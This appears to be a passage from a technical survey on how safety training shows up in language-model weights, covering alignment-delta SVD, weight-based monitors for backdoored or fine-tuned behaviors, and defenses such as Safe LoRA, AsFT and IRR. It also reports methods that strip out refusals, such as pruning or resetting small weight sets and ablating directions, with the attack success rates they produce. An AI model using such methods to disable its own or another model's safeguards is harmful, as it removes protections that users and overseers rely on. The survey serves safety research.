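If the layer receives the input (1, 1), the delta adds (4, 4) to its output, which is the input multiplied by 4. For the input (1, −1), it adds (2, −2), which is the input multiplied by 2. No other input of the same length gets a stronger response than (1, 1). The multipliers 4 and 2 are the delta's singular values, and the two inputs, scaled to length one, are its singular vectors. Each singular value has a right singular vector, which describes the input, and a left singular vector, which describes the output. The right and left vectors are the same in this example but usually differ.

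SVD also splits the delta into a sum of two matrices, one for each singular value. The matrix for the top direction has a 2 in every position, and the other has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere. A magnitude ranking would put the two 3s first, but the top direction depends on all four weights equally. The squares of the singular values, 16 and 4, add up to 20, which is also the sum of the squared weight changes. Researchers call this sum the delta's energy, and the top direction accounts for 80% of it.

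### How safety training changes MLP weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used these tools in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* to study what safety training does to a model. They mainly worked with a very small transformer and an artificial language. Each request combined a task with an object, much as "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb" share a task but have different objects. The combination determined whether a request was unsafe, so the model couldn't rely on one forbidden word. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe requests with a special token that represented a refusal.

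Jain and colleagues compared three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted answers. All three made small changes to the MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs toward the null space, the set of inputs that the weight matrix turns into zeros. In this section's opening example, (1, 1) entered the null space when every weight fell by 0.5. The changes affected safe inputs much less, so the model's activations formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests. To check their conclusions on real language models, they ran similar analyses on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

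Their account also explains why some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) succeed. The activations for a jailbreak prompt look more like those for a safe request, so the changed weights don't suppress them. On this account, the delta acts on a request only after other parts of the network have represented it as unsafe. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that refusals rely on representations of harm from pretraining. It also means that a delta could be quite specific to refusal and still leave out much of what refusal depends on.

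The artificial setting makes the mechanism easy to see, but refusal is much simpler there than in a chat model, because the toy model only had to produce one fixed token. Llama's alignment delta also contains much besides refusal, so it is harder to tie to safety alone.

### Monitoring a model along the top directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built on the work of Jain and colleagues to look for behaviors that fine-tuning added to a model. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data. In every layer, they apply SVD to the weight changes of two matrices, which write the outputs of the attention block and the MLP. They keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each change, which gives 40 directions per layer.

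As the model processes ordinary prompts, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. It flags any prompt or answer containing a token whose similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include the new value. If new prompts resemble the old ones, the chance that the nth prompt sets a new high or low for a given direction is at most about 2/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so the false positive rate after a million ordinary prompts should be below about 0.26%.

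Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. They also tested it on models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a topic, to see whether it would flag questions about that topic:

| What fine-tuning added | Answers flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
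| LoRA backdoor with several triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoors, three trigger types | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning backdoors | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker, trained to block harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

They attribute the weak result for the LoRA backdoor with several triggers to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that also appear often in ordinary chats. Detection was much better when they repeated the run with other words. The low figure for hazardous knowledge has no such simple explanation, so the method misses some of what fine-tuning adds.

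High detection rates show that activations along these directions change when the behavior appears, but not that the directions cause it. To test causation, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the activations' components along selected directions. In the Circuit Breaker model, doing this and adding a short text to the prompt raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 82.08%. This is good evidence that directions taken from the weight change can be necessary for an aligned behavior, although the added text may explain part of the increase.

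Circuit Breaker's fine-tuning had a narrow purpose, so its delta should mostly reflect that purpose. The deltas of ordinary chat models are much more mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the highest and lowest scores on each direction. The word "refusal" appeared in the descriptions of 1.6% of OLMo's directions, 5.4% of Qwen's and 5.5% of Llama's. "Multilingual" appeared in the descriptions of 47% to 67%. These short descriptions are only a rough guide, but they suggest that refusal is a small part of what the leading directions of an alignment delta do.

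### Using the delta to protect safety

Several defenses nevertheless treat the alignment delta as a safety direction. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a later LoRA update ΔW by a matrix C made from each layer's alignment delta V, keeping only the part of the update along the delta's directions. In any layer where the cosine between ΔW and CΔW is too low, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. The method needs no data or further training.

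Hsu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR from 3.03% to 95.76%. Applying Safe LoRA to every layer returned the ASR to 3.03%. In a more realistic test, they mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue-summarization examples. Ordinary LoRA training gave an ASR of 45.45%, and replacing the update in seven layers reduced this to 8.79%. The summary-quality score fell only slightly, from 50.66% to 49.79%. After training on the harmless Alpaca data, Safe LoRA cut the ASR from 86.67% to 6.67%.

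*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint during training, by adding a loss penalty that grows with the part of the update outside the alignment delta. Without this penalty, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests after training on a mixture of news classification and 10% harmful data. AsFT reduced this to 4.0% with the same classification accuracy, 84.3%. Safe LoRA reached 5.6% but reduced accuracy to 81.2%. Averaged over four models, AsFT lowered the share of unsafe answers from 43.1% to 7.6%.

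Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by describing a "narrow safety basin". They measured how far they could move the weights of three models before safety broke down. The safe distance along the alignment delta was 13 times the distance along a harmful fine-tuning direction in Llama-2, 44 times in Qwen-2 and 67 times in Gemma-2. But harmful training is designed to weaken safety, so its direction can't represent every direction outside the delta. Random directions are also almost perpendicular to the delta, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models stay safe after moderate random changes.

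In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduce IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), which marks a weight's change as suspicious if its sign is opposite to that weight's entry in a safety vector, for example if fine-tuning lowers a weight that safety training raised. They compute the safety vector as the aligned model minus a copy fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful answers, so it should contain less general instruction-following than a vector computed by subtracting the base model. IRR undoes suspicious changes only on weights with high Fisher information for refusals, where small changes affect refusals most. It then adjusts the remaining changes to make up for any loss in performance on the new task.

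After Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on math problems, 80.12% of its responses to direct harmful requests were safe. IRR raised that share to 99.56%, while math accuracy fell only slightly, from 43.06% to 42.91%. On jailbreak prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 35.25% to 79.65%. Safe LoRA was slightly safer on both tests but cut math accuracy to 22.61%.

### Are the directions specific to safety?

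Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption behind such defenses on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each aligned model on math problems, which they treated as useful training, and separately on harmful answers. They applied SVD to the alignment delta and kept only the part of each new update that lay along the delta's top directions. If these directions were specific to safety, restricting updates to them should affect harmful training differently from math training.

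They first measured the energy-kept ratio,

E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the new update, P projects it onto the chosen directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. A ratio of 0.25 means that a quarter of the update's energy remains. The ratio rose steadily as they included more directions, at about the same rate for math and harmful updates. It was also about the same when they chose directions at random, either from the delta's own singular vectors or from an unrelated random matrix. Neither kind of training was concentrated in the delta's top directions.

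However, the top directions had a larger effect on behavior. The table below, calculated from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores, shows how much of each update's full effect remained when they kept only a quarter of the delta's directions, either the top quarter or a random quarter. For math, the effect is the gain in accuracy on grade-school problems. For harmful training, it is the rise in a harmfulness score, measured on a scale of 1 to 5.

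| Model | Math gain: top | Math gain: random | Harm increase: top | Harm increase: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. On this view, they are just directions in which the model's behavior changes easily. The results for the two smallest models fit this view well. In the three larger models, the top directions had a clearer advantage for harmful training than for math, so there may be some link to safety. But the math gains were small and the scores are rounded to whole percentage points, so a one-point difference in accuracy moves the Qwen-2.5 7B figures by 14 percentage points.

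They also tried removing the top directions from an update, using a training set of 80% math and 20% harmful answers. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, but math accuracy did fall faster. A developer who filtered updates this way would therefore lose more useful learning than with random directions and get no extra protection. The results were similar when they projected single layers of one model, and when they aligned another model with DPO. General knowledge scores stayed stable in the two models they checked, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the changes in harmfulness.

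Another test compared the dominant directions of different updates. The largest overlap was between the math and harmful updates. If the model had a dedicated safety region, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because one makes the model safer and the other makes it less safe. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests that different kinds of fine-tuning reuse the same adaptable directions.

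The evidence on the narrower safety delta is weaker because the models trained only on safe answers were not very safe. For Llama-2 7B, the harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. A delta from such weak safety training may contain too little safety for a test to detect.

Projection also ignores signs, which matter in task arithmetic. It treats an update along a direction and an update in the opposite direction as equally close to the delta. For example, an update of −V would turn the aligned model back into the base model, but it lies entirely within the delta's directions, so an exact projection would leave it unchanged and AsFT's penalty on it would be zero, whereas IRR would mark every one of its changes as suspicious. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues therefore count strongly against defenses that keep or remove whole sets of directions,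 but they don't rule out that the delta's signs carry useful information.

### How a defense can work without a safety direction

A defense can restore safety just by shrinking the later update. In the extreme case, deleting the whole update restores the aligned model and all its refusals but removes the new skill. Testing whether a direction matters therefore requires a comparison with other ways of shrinking the update by the same amount.

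Safe LoRA's standard formula can greatly shrink weight updates. It multiplies them by C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where V is the weight change from alignment, Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This approximates a true projection, which would keep the part of an update along the chosen directions at full size. For a square matrix, the average factor by which C scales an update, across all directions, equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If alignment typically changed weights by 0.001, C would shrink an update in an average direction by a factor of 1,000. Directions with large singular values would keep more, but most of the update would be lost.

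The experiments fit this explanation. After training on only harmful examples, the Llama-2 model with Safe LoRA in every layer scored almost the same as the original model on harmfulness (1.055 against 1.058) and general usefulness (6.34 against 6.31). In the math experiment by Wu and colleagues, Safe LoRA brought the model's safety to within 0.04 percentage points of the original but lowered its math accuracy to 22.61%. Ponkshe and colleagues measured about 20% for the aligned Llama-2 7B before any math training, so Safe LoRA seems to have undone nearly all the learning. The dialogue experiment differed in replacing the update in only seven layers, and the model kept its new skill. The cosine scores may have identified the layers where the update did the most harm. One could test whether the delta's directions also helped by deleting the update in the same seven layers and checking whether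 the model becomes just as safe.

A true projection can have the opposite problem and change nothing. This happens when V is a square matrix with full rank, because its directions then cover the whole space. Hsu and colleagues reduced harmfulness to 1.18 with what they call the exact projection, so the matrix they computed must have covered less than the whole space. Ponkshe and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the top directions.

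AsFT may also work partly by limiting the size of the weight update. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.00063 between harmful updates and the alignment delta. If we treat the delta as a single direction, less than a millionth of a harmful update's energy lies along it, so penalizing the rest is almost the same as penalizing the entire update. This would also explain why penalizing only the part along the delta, as they did in an opposite experiment, didn't reduce harmful answers, since that part was almost zero. Their formula works on whole matrices, however, so it can allow more than one direction and be more selective than this single-direction estimate implies. They also point out that random directions had a larger cosine with the delta, about 0.0085, and take this as a sign that the delta encodes safety. But both values are within half a degree of a right angle, and if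 harmful training mainly reversed alignment, the cosine should be clearly negative.

The evidence that the delta itself helps is better for IRR. When Wu and colleagues undid randomly chosen changes instead of the ones IRR selects, the model still became safer, as shrinking the update should make it, but its performance on the new task fell much more. Using Fisher information without the sign test also hurt performance on that task, so the signs of the safety vector did help to separate harmful changes from useful ones. That vector came from a model deliberately trained to give harmful answers, and the ordinary difference between an aligned model and its base may not work as well.

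## Gradient attribution: estimating the effect of changing a weight

The exact test of whether a weight matters for refusal is to change it and run the model again, but a model with eight billion weights would need eight billion of these tests. Gradient attribution estimates the effects from one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find slopes. The pass gives the slope of the loss for every weight, which is roughly how the loss would change if that weight changed. Unlike update magnitude, the slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the weight.

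### From a slope to a score

If a weight changes by a small amount Δw, the loss L changes by about

ΔL ≈ g · Δw

where g is the slope of the loss for that weight. This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the loss as a straight line. If several weights change, the estimate is the sum of their products.

The formula works for any change to a weight. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, so Δw = −w and the loss changes by about −g · w. Undoing alignment training means returning the weight to its base value, so Δw = W₀ − W₁. The two estimates can differ greatly. Suppose alignment training raised a weight from 0.498 to 0.5, and the slope of the loss on refusals is −0.02. Removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.01, while undoing its training would raise it by only about 0.00004.

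Most of the work on refusal uses a score for removal called SNIP, short for single-shot network pruning. (Pruning means removing weights to make a network smaller.) Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, gave each weight an imaginary switch, set to 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. They then computed the slope of the loss with respect to the switch. Turning the switch down by 1% shrinks the weight by 1%, so the slope depends on the weight's size as well as on g. As *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows, the score works out as

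SNIP = |w · g|

which is the size of the estimated change in loss when the weight is removed.

### Why the absolute value comes before the average

Researchers normally average the score over many examples, and the result depends on whether they take absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose w · g is +0.3 on one refusal and −0.3 on another. Averaging first gives zero, which suggests that the weight does nothing, while taking absolute values first gives 0.3.

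This kind of cancellation is common in trained models. Training keeps adjusting a weight as long as that lowers the average loss, so the average slope ends up close to zero, even though individual examples still pull the weight in both directions. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) pointed this out for image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. If the products follow a bell curve centered on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so the score measures how strongly the weight affects individual examples. Molchanov and colleagues found that networks were more accurate when pruned by absolute changes than by signed ones.

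The absolute value has a cost, because a weight that supports refusals and a weight that works against them can get the same score.

### Where the estimate fails

The loss can have a slope of almost zero with respect to a weight that the behavior completely depends on. Suppose one weight, w, determines whether a toy model refuses, and the probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 10, the model refuses 99.995% of the time and the slope of the loss is only −0.000045. The first-order estimate is therefore that removing the weight, by setting it to 0, would raise the loss by 0.00045. The probability of refusing would actually drop to 50%, and the loss would rise by 0.69, about 1,500 times the estimate.

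A chat model that almost never fails to refuse may be in a similar position. SNIP uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can still work if all the slopes shrink by about the same factor, but they may not. Lee and colleagues warned that very large weights can cause a related problem by pushing activations into a flat region where the slopes carry little information.

Older pruning methods added a term for the curvature of the loss, ½ · h · Δw², where h measures how quickly the slope changes. This corrects part of the error for large changes but is slow to compute. In Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, one such method took 30 times as long as the first-order score.

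Neither version accounts for weights that depend on each other. If either of two weights can produce a refusal alone, both get low scores, even though removing both would stop the refusals. Molchanov and colleagues assume that parameters act independently, while acknowledging that they don't. Some experiments on refusal remove more than 200 million weights at a time, so researchers can use the scores only to choose candidate weights, which they then have to remove to see what happens.

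### Wanda: a score without gradients

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a simpler score called Wanda. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input:

Wanda = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs over a set of sample texts. In large language models, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. The score needs only a forward pass, in which the model reads text as usual.

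Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, and its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Choosing the same number of weights by size alone reduced accuracy to 46.9%. They ranked weights separately within each row of a matrix, so every output lost the same share of its inputs. In language models, this ranking worked better than ranking a whole layer together.

Wanda estimates how much a layer's own output would change, but not whether the change affects the model's answer. It also does not separate behaviors well. All the weights that receive the same input share the same ‖x‖, so switching from refusals to ordinary answers multiplies their scores by the same factor. SNIP scores can change by different factors because each weight has its own slope. For pruning that aims to preserve general ability, *Wanda++* (2025) also adds slopes back into the score and cites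 earlier evidence that they still help.

### Separating refusal from general ability

Wei and colleagues were the first to use these scores to look for the weights behind refusals in chat models. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. Their safety dataset paired harmful requests from AdvBench with refusals written by the 7B model. Their utility dataset contained ordinary instructions and answers, with anything related to safety filtered out. They scored every weight on 128 examples from each dataset.

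Removing the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed the refusals, along with nearly all of the model's other abilities. The 7B model's average accuracy on six reasoning and language tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Several of these tests use yes-or-no questions, and I estimate that random guessing would score about 0.375, so the model did no better than chance.

This happens because the loss on a refusal depends on much more than the decision to refuse. To write "I cannot help with that", a model has to read the request and produce grammatical English, so any weight needed for those tasks also gets a high safety score. A model that can no longer write sentences can't refuse, and phrase matching counts its gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

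They therefore listed the top few percent of weights for safety and for utility separately, and removed only the weights that were on the safety list but not the utility list. Removing 2.41% of the 7B model's weights this way raised the ASR to 92% and left accuracy at 0.51. This is much more selective than removing the top safety weights, but "mostly intact" overstates what remained, because the model lost about a third of its accuracy above chance.

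Removing fewer weights did less damage but made the model vulnerable to attacks. The original 13B model resisted every prompt with an adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that an attacker adds to get past refusals. After Wei and colleagues removed 0.93% of its weights, these prompts succeeded 92% of the time, while plain harmful requests succeeded 16% of the time. Whether a set of weights counts as necessary for refusal therefore depends on how strong an attack the test uses.

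They also tried removing directions instead of single weights. They applied SVD to each layer's outputs on refusals and removed the leading directions, except for the parts shared with ordinary answers. With at most six of 4,096 directions removed from each matrix, the 7B model's ASR on plain requests reached 71% and its accuracy stayed at 0.58. This separated refusal from general ability more cleanly than removing single weights did.

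How well an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block) detects harmful requests was a poor guide to which parameters carry the refusal behavior. More than half of the 7B model's heads contained enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. Yet at any given level of general accuracy, removing the heads that did this best weakened refusals less than subtracting the utility list did.

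Wei and colleagues took the same share of weights from every row for their safety list, as Sun and colleagues do in pruning. This method spreads the list over all the layers, so the spread is not by itself evidence that safety depends on every layer.

### Keeping the sign

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers. They kept the sign of w · g. Removing a weight changes the loss by about −g · w, so a negative product on harmful answers marks a weight that helps produce them, and a positive product marks one that suppresses them. For general ability they used absolute values, because they wanted to protect every influential weight, regardless of the direction of its effect.

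Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers in three Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, even under strong jailbreaks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this amounts to 40,000 to 80,000 weights. General test scores mostly stayed close to their original levels. The largest drop was in following instructions, partly because the models began to refuse some harmless requests, such as questions about financial advice.

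Two controls make this more convincing. Orgad and colleagues removed random weights of similar size from the same matrices, and separately removed the next weights in the ranking, but neither reproduced the effect. They also tried to isolate factual knowledge with the same method and couldn't do so without harming other abilities. This suggests that subtracting a utility list does not make every ability look separable.

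Alignment training seems to produce much of the separation. Reducing harmful answers usually lowered general ability by a similar amount in pretrained models, but by far less in aligned models. Orgad and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through training. After supervised fine-tuning, the separation mostly reflected refusals and collapsed when they disabled refusing. From the DPO stage onward, it remained even with refusing disabled. They concede that only a controlled experiment could distinguish the effect of alignment from that of further training in general. Still, these results are evidence that alignment training can change how a behavior is arranged in the weights, even one learned in pretraining.

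The method also found weights that suppress harmful answers. Removing them weakened refusals about as much as removing the set found by Wei and colleagues, which is about 2,600 times as large. Orgad and colleagues report a 0.02% overlap between the two sets and call it near zero, which may be misleading. If the figure is a Jaccard index (the number of shared weights divided by the number in at least one of the sets), which they use elsewhere, it cannot exceed about 0.04% because the sets differ so much in size. An overlap of 0.02% would then mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

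The weights also differ between kinds of misbehavior. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, for example about medicine, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues reduced this effect by removing a small set of weights before the fine-tuning. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not reduce it, so the weights identified for one aligned behavior may be of little use for another.

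### Expected Safety Impact

SNIP judges a weight by how its removal would affect the probability of particular example answers. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, wanted a score tied more closely to safety itself. Their Expected Safety Impact (ESI) is

ESI = |σ · ∂S/∂w|

where S is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, ∂S/∂w is its slope for the weight, and σ is the standard deviation of the weights, which stands in for the size of a typical change.

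S is computed by having the model answer harmful requests and having a second model, Llama Guard 3, estimate the probability that each answer is safe. The gradient of S with respect to the model's weights is difficult to compute because the model chooses discrete tokens, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the choice unchanged. Qi, Wu and colleagues replace each chosen token with a weighted blend of all possible tokens. The blend changes smoothly as the model's weights change, so they can compute the gradient of Llama Guard 3's estimate with respect to those weights.

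A single weight has only one value, so the standard deviation σ must be computed over a group of weights, which the paper doesn't specify. Every weight in a group gets the same σ, so the ranking within the group depends only on the slope. σ can only raise or lower a whole group's scores relative to those of other groups.

Qi, Wu and colleagues tested the score by adding random noise to the highest-ranked weights and measuring the ASR on HarmBench, a different set of requests from the one they used for scoring. They compared ESI with SNIP, Wanda, the plain slope of the loss and a score based on switching off neurons. In Llama-3-8B, noise on the top 1% of weights raised the ASR from 15.3% to 59.1%. The best rival score, SNIP, reached 37.6%, while noise on a random 1% gave 15.6%. ESI also led in the other models:

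| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Best rival's top 1% | ESI's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, aligned | 13.0% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 55.1% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

The gap between ESI and random weights is large and consistent, and it changed little when a different judge provided the safety scores. GPT-4o rated the final answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully carried out the harmful request, so gibberish could not have inflated the ASR.

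The comparison between scores is less clear, because the choice of noise can favor one score over another. SNIP predicts the effect of removing a weight, which changes large weights the most. Noise of equal strength changes all weights by similar amounts, and the plain slope is the natural first-order score for such changes. Qi, Wu and colleagues don't report how strong their noise was. The test also doesn't show how much of ESI's advantage comes from the judge and how much from σ.

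Random noise also has no preferred direction, so if the first-order estimate held, noise would make a model safer about as often as less safe. But noise on the top ESI weights raised the ASR in all eight models tested, at every share of weights from 0.1% to 5%. The noise must have been large enough for curvature and interactions to matter. ESI found weights that refusal is sensitive to, though its formula doesn't account for why disturbing them raised the ASR so consistently.

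Adding noise to the top ESI weights of the Qwen2.5 14B base model made it less safe, even though it had no explicit safety training. Some weights may therefore already affect safety before alignment training, and a weight delta would miss them if training left them unchanged. However, Qwen is an imperfect test case because Orgad and colleagues found that pretrained Qwen models already refuse some requests, which suggests some earlier alignment.

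In ordinary models, many of the weights that ESI scores as important are in the middle layers' value matrices, which determine what information an attention block passes on. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, more of them are in the later layers' MLPs.

Training only the high-ESI weights can also be enough to teach refusals. Qi, Wu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on safe answers for 100 steps, changing only the top 1% of weights. The ASR fell from 41.2% to 5.2%, close to the 4.0% from training every weight. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 32.7%, but the random weights may have needed more steps, since weights with steep slopes learn fastest by definition. Qi, Wu and colleagues also tested freezing high-scoring weights during later fine-tuning, and got the opposite result from Wei and colleagues.

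### Learning which changes matter

The scores so far describe the aligned model's weights, not the changes that alignment training made to them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution to the alignment delta, to find which weights would have to return to their base values for a Llama model to stop refusing while keeping its other abilities. This directly tests whether part of the delta is necessary for refusal.

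One approach is to multiply each weight's change by its slope. Arora and colleagues used an improved version called Expected Gradients, which averages the slope over points between the aligned and base weights. In the toy model with a single weight, multiplying the weight's change by its average slope from 10 to 0 would give the full 0.69 rise in loss. Averaging handles flat slopes and large changes, but the method still gives each weight a separate share of the total, and those shares may not predict the effect of returning only some of the weights to their base values.

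Matryoshka attribution scores each row of a weight matrix, such as the weights that feed a single MLP neuron, by trying many combinations of rows. At each step it picks a random number of rows to keep and mixes aligned and base weights according to the current scores. The mixed model answers some prompts, a judge rates the answers, and the method uses the ratings to adjust the scores. The aligned and base weights themselves stay fixed. Because the number of rows varies, the result is a single ranking that works for sets of any size, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. Arora and colleagues proved that the first step of this process amounts to a version of change times slope. Later steps can improve on it by accounting for how the rows interact.

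They then reset the top 1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights to their base values:

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Math | Following instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| 1% reset, chosen by Matryoshka | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| 1% reset, chosen by Expected Gradients | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Base | 52.7 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

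With the learned ranking, refusals almost disappeared and general ability hardly changed. The model also became more harmful than the base model, probably because it kept the ability to follow instructions that it had gained from alignment training. The effect carried over to a second set of harmful requests not used to learn the scores. Resetting 2% of a smaller, one-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

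This is the clearest evidence so far that a small part of an alignment delta can be necessary for refusal and largely separate from the rest of what alignment training taught. But finding that part took prompts, a judge and a search in addition to the delta, much as Panigrahi and colleagues needed a search guided by labels to improve on a magnitude ranking. Arora and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the 1% of rows that changed most, so it does not show how well selecting rows by update magnitude alone would work. Resetting weights also tests only whether the changes are necessary for refusal. Adding the same 1% of changes to the base model might not be enough to make it refuse.

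## Fisher information: where small changes matter most

Gradient attribution estimates how much a loss would rise if a weight changed, whereas Fisher information measures how much a small change in the weights would shift the model's answers. This matches the practical concern in fine-tuning, where a developer mostly wants an aligned model's refusals to stay the same while a customer's data slightly changes billions of weights.

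### From a weight change to a change in answers

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. For each possible answer, it takes the logarithm of the old model's probability minus the logarithm of the new model's. It then averages these differences, weighting each by the old model's probability of giving that answer. The result is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise.

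The earlier toy model has a single weight w and an input of 1. It refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise complies. As w increases, the log-probability of refusing changes with slope 1 − p, and the log-probability of complying changes with slope −p. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these slopes cancel, because p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. They cancel in every model, since probabilities must add up to one. A first-order estimate of the divergence is therefore always zero.

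The second-order term depends on the curvature of the log-probabilities. Because probabilities add up to one, the average curvature also equals minus the average squared slope. That average squared slope is the Fisher information, which in the toy model is

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A small change Δ produces a divergence of about ½FΔ². At p = 0.5, F is 0.25, so a change of 0.2 should give a divergence of 0.0050, close to the exact figure of 0.00499.

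With many weights, F becomes a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes for weights i and j, taken over a set of prompts and over the answers the model itself would give. If Δ is the list of all the weight changes, the rule becomes

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses this approximation to derive natural gradient descent, a training method that limits how much each step changes the model's output probabilities rather than its weights.

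The formula combines a weight delta with a measure of sensitivity. If we ignore interactions between weights, a weight that moves by 0.002 and has a Fisher score of 1 adds 0.000002 to the divergence. A weight that moves by 0.0005 but has a score of 100 adds 0.0000125, about six times as much.

### What the approximations leave out

A model with eight billion weights has a Fisher matrix with 64 quintillion entries, so researchers compute only part of it. They most commonly use the diagonal, which keeps one score per weight (its average squared slope) and leaves out all interactions between weights.

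Suppose the toy model has two weights, both with an input of 1, so that its answer depends only on their sum. At p = 0.5, all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 0.25. If one weight rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the answers don't change. The full matrix correctly gives a divergence of zero, but the diagonal alone overestimates it at 0.0025. If both weights rise by 0.1, the full matrix gives 0.005, and the diagonal still gives 0.0025, which is now an underestimate.

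The full matrix has one sensitive direction, in which both weights move together, and one that doesn't affect the answers. These directions are its eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues (0.5 and 0 here) measure the sensitivity along each. Researchers often call the largest eigenvalue the "sharpness". When a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the matrix is approximately low-rank, and most small changes to the weights have little effect.

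A block-wise Fisher keeps the interactions between weights in the same matrix and drops those between matrices. It would miss, for example, a change in an attention matrix that cancels a change in the MLP after it. Even one block is too large to store in full, since a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has a Fisher block with about 280 trillion entries.

Researchers also save time by using the answers in the dataset, which gives a version called the empirical Fisher. The definition of Fisher information instead calls for answers drawn from the model's own probabilities, as *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains. For safety, the dataset answer is usually a written refusal, so the empirical Fisher leaves out the compliant answers that the model might also give. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for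 Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature, and argued that the conditions under which it agrees with the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice.

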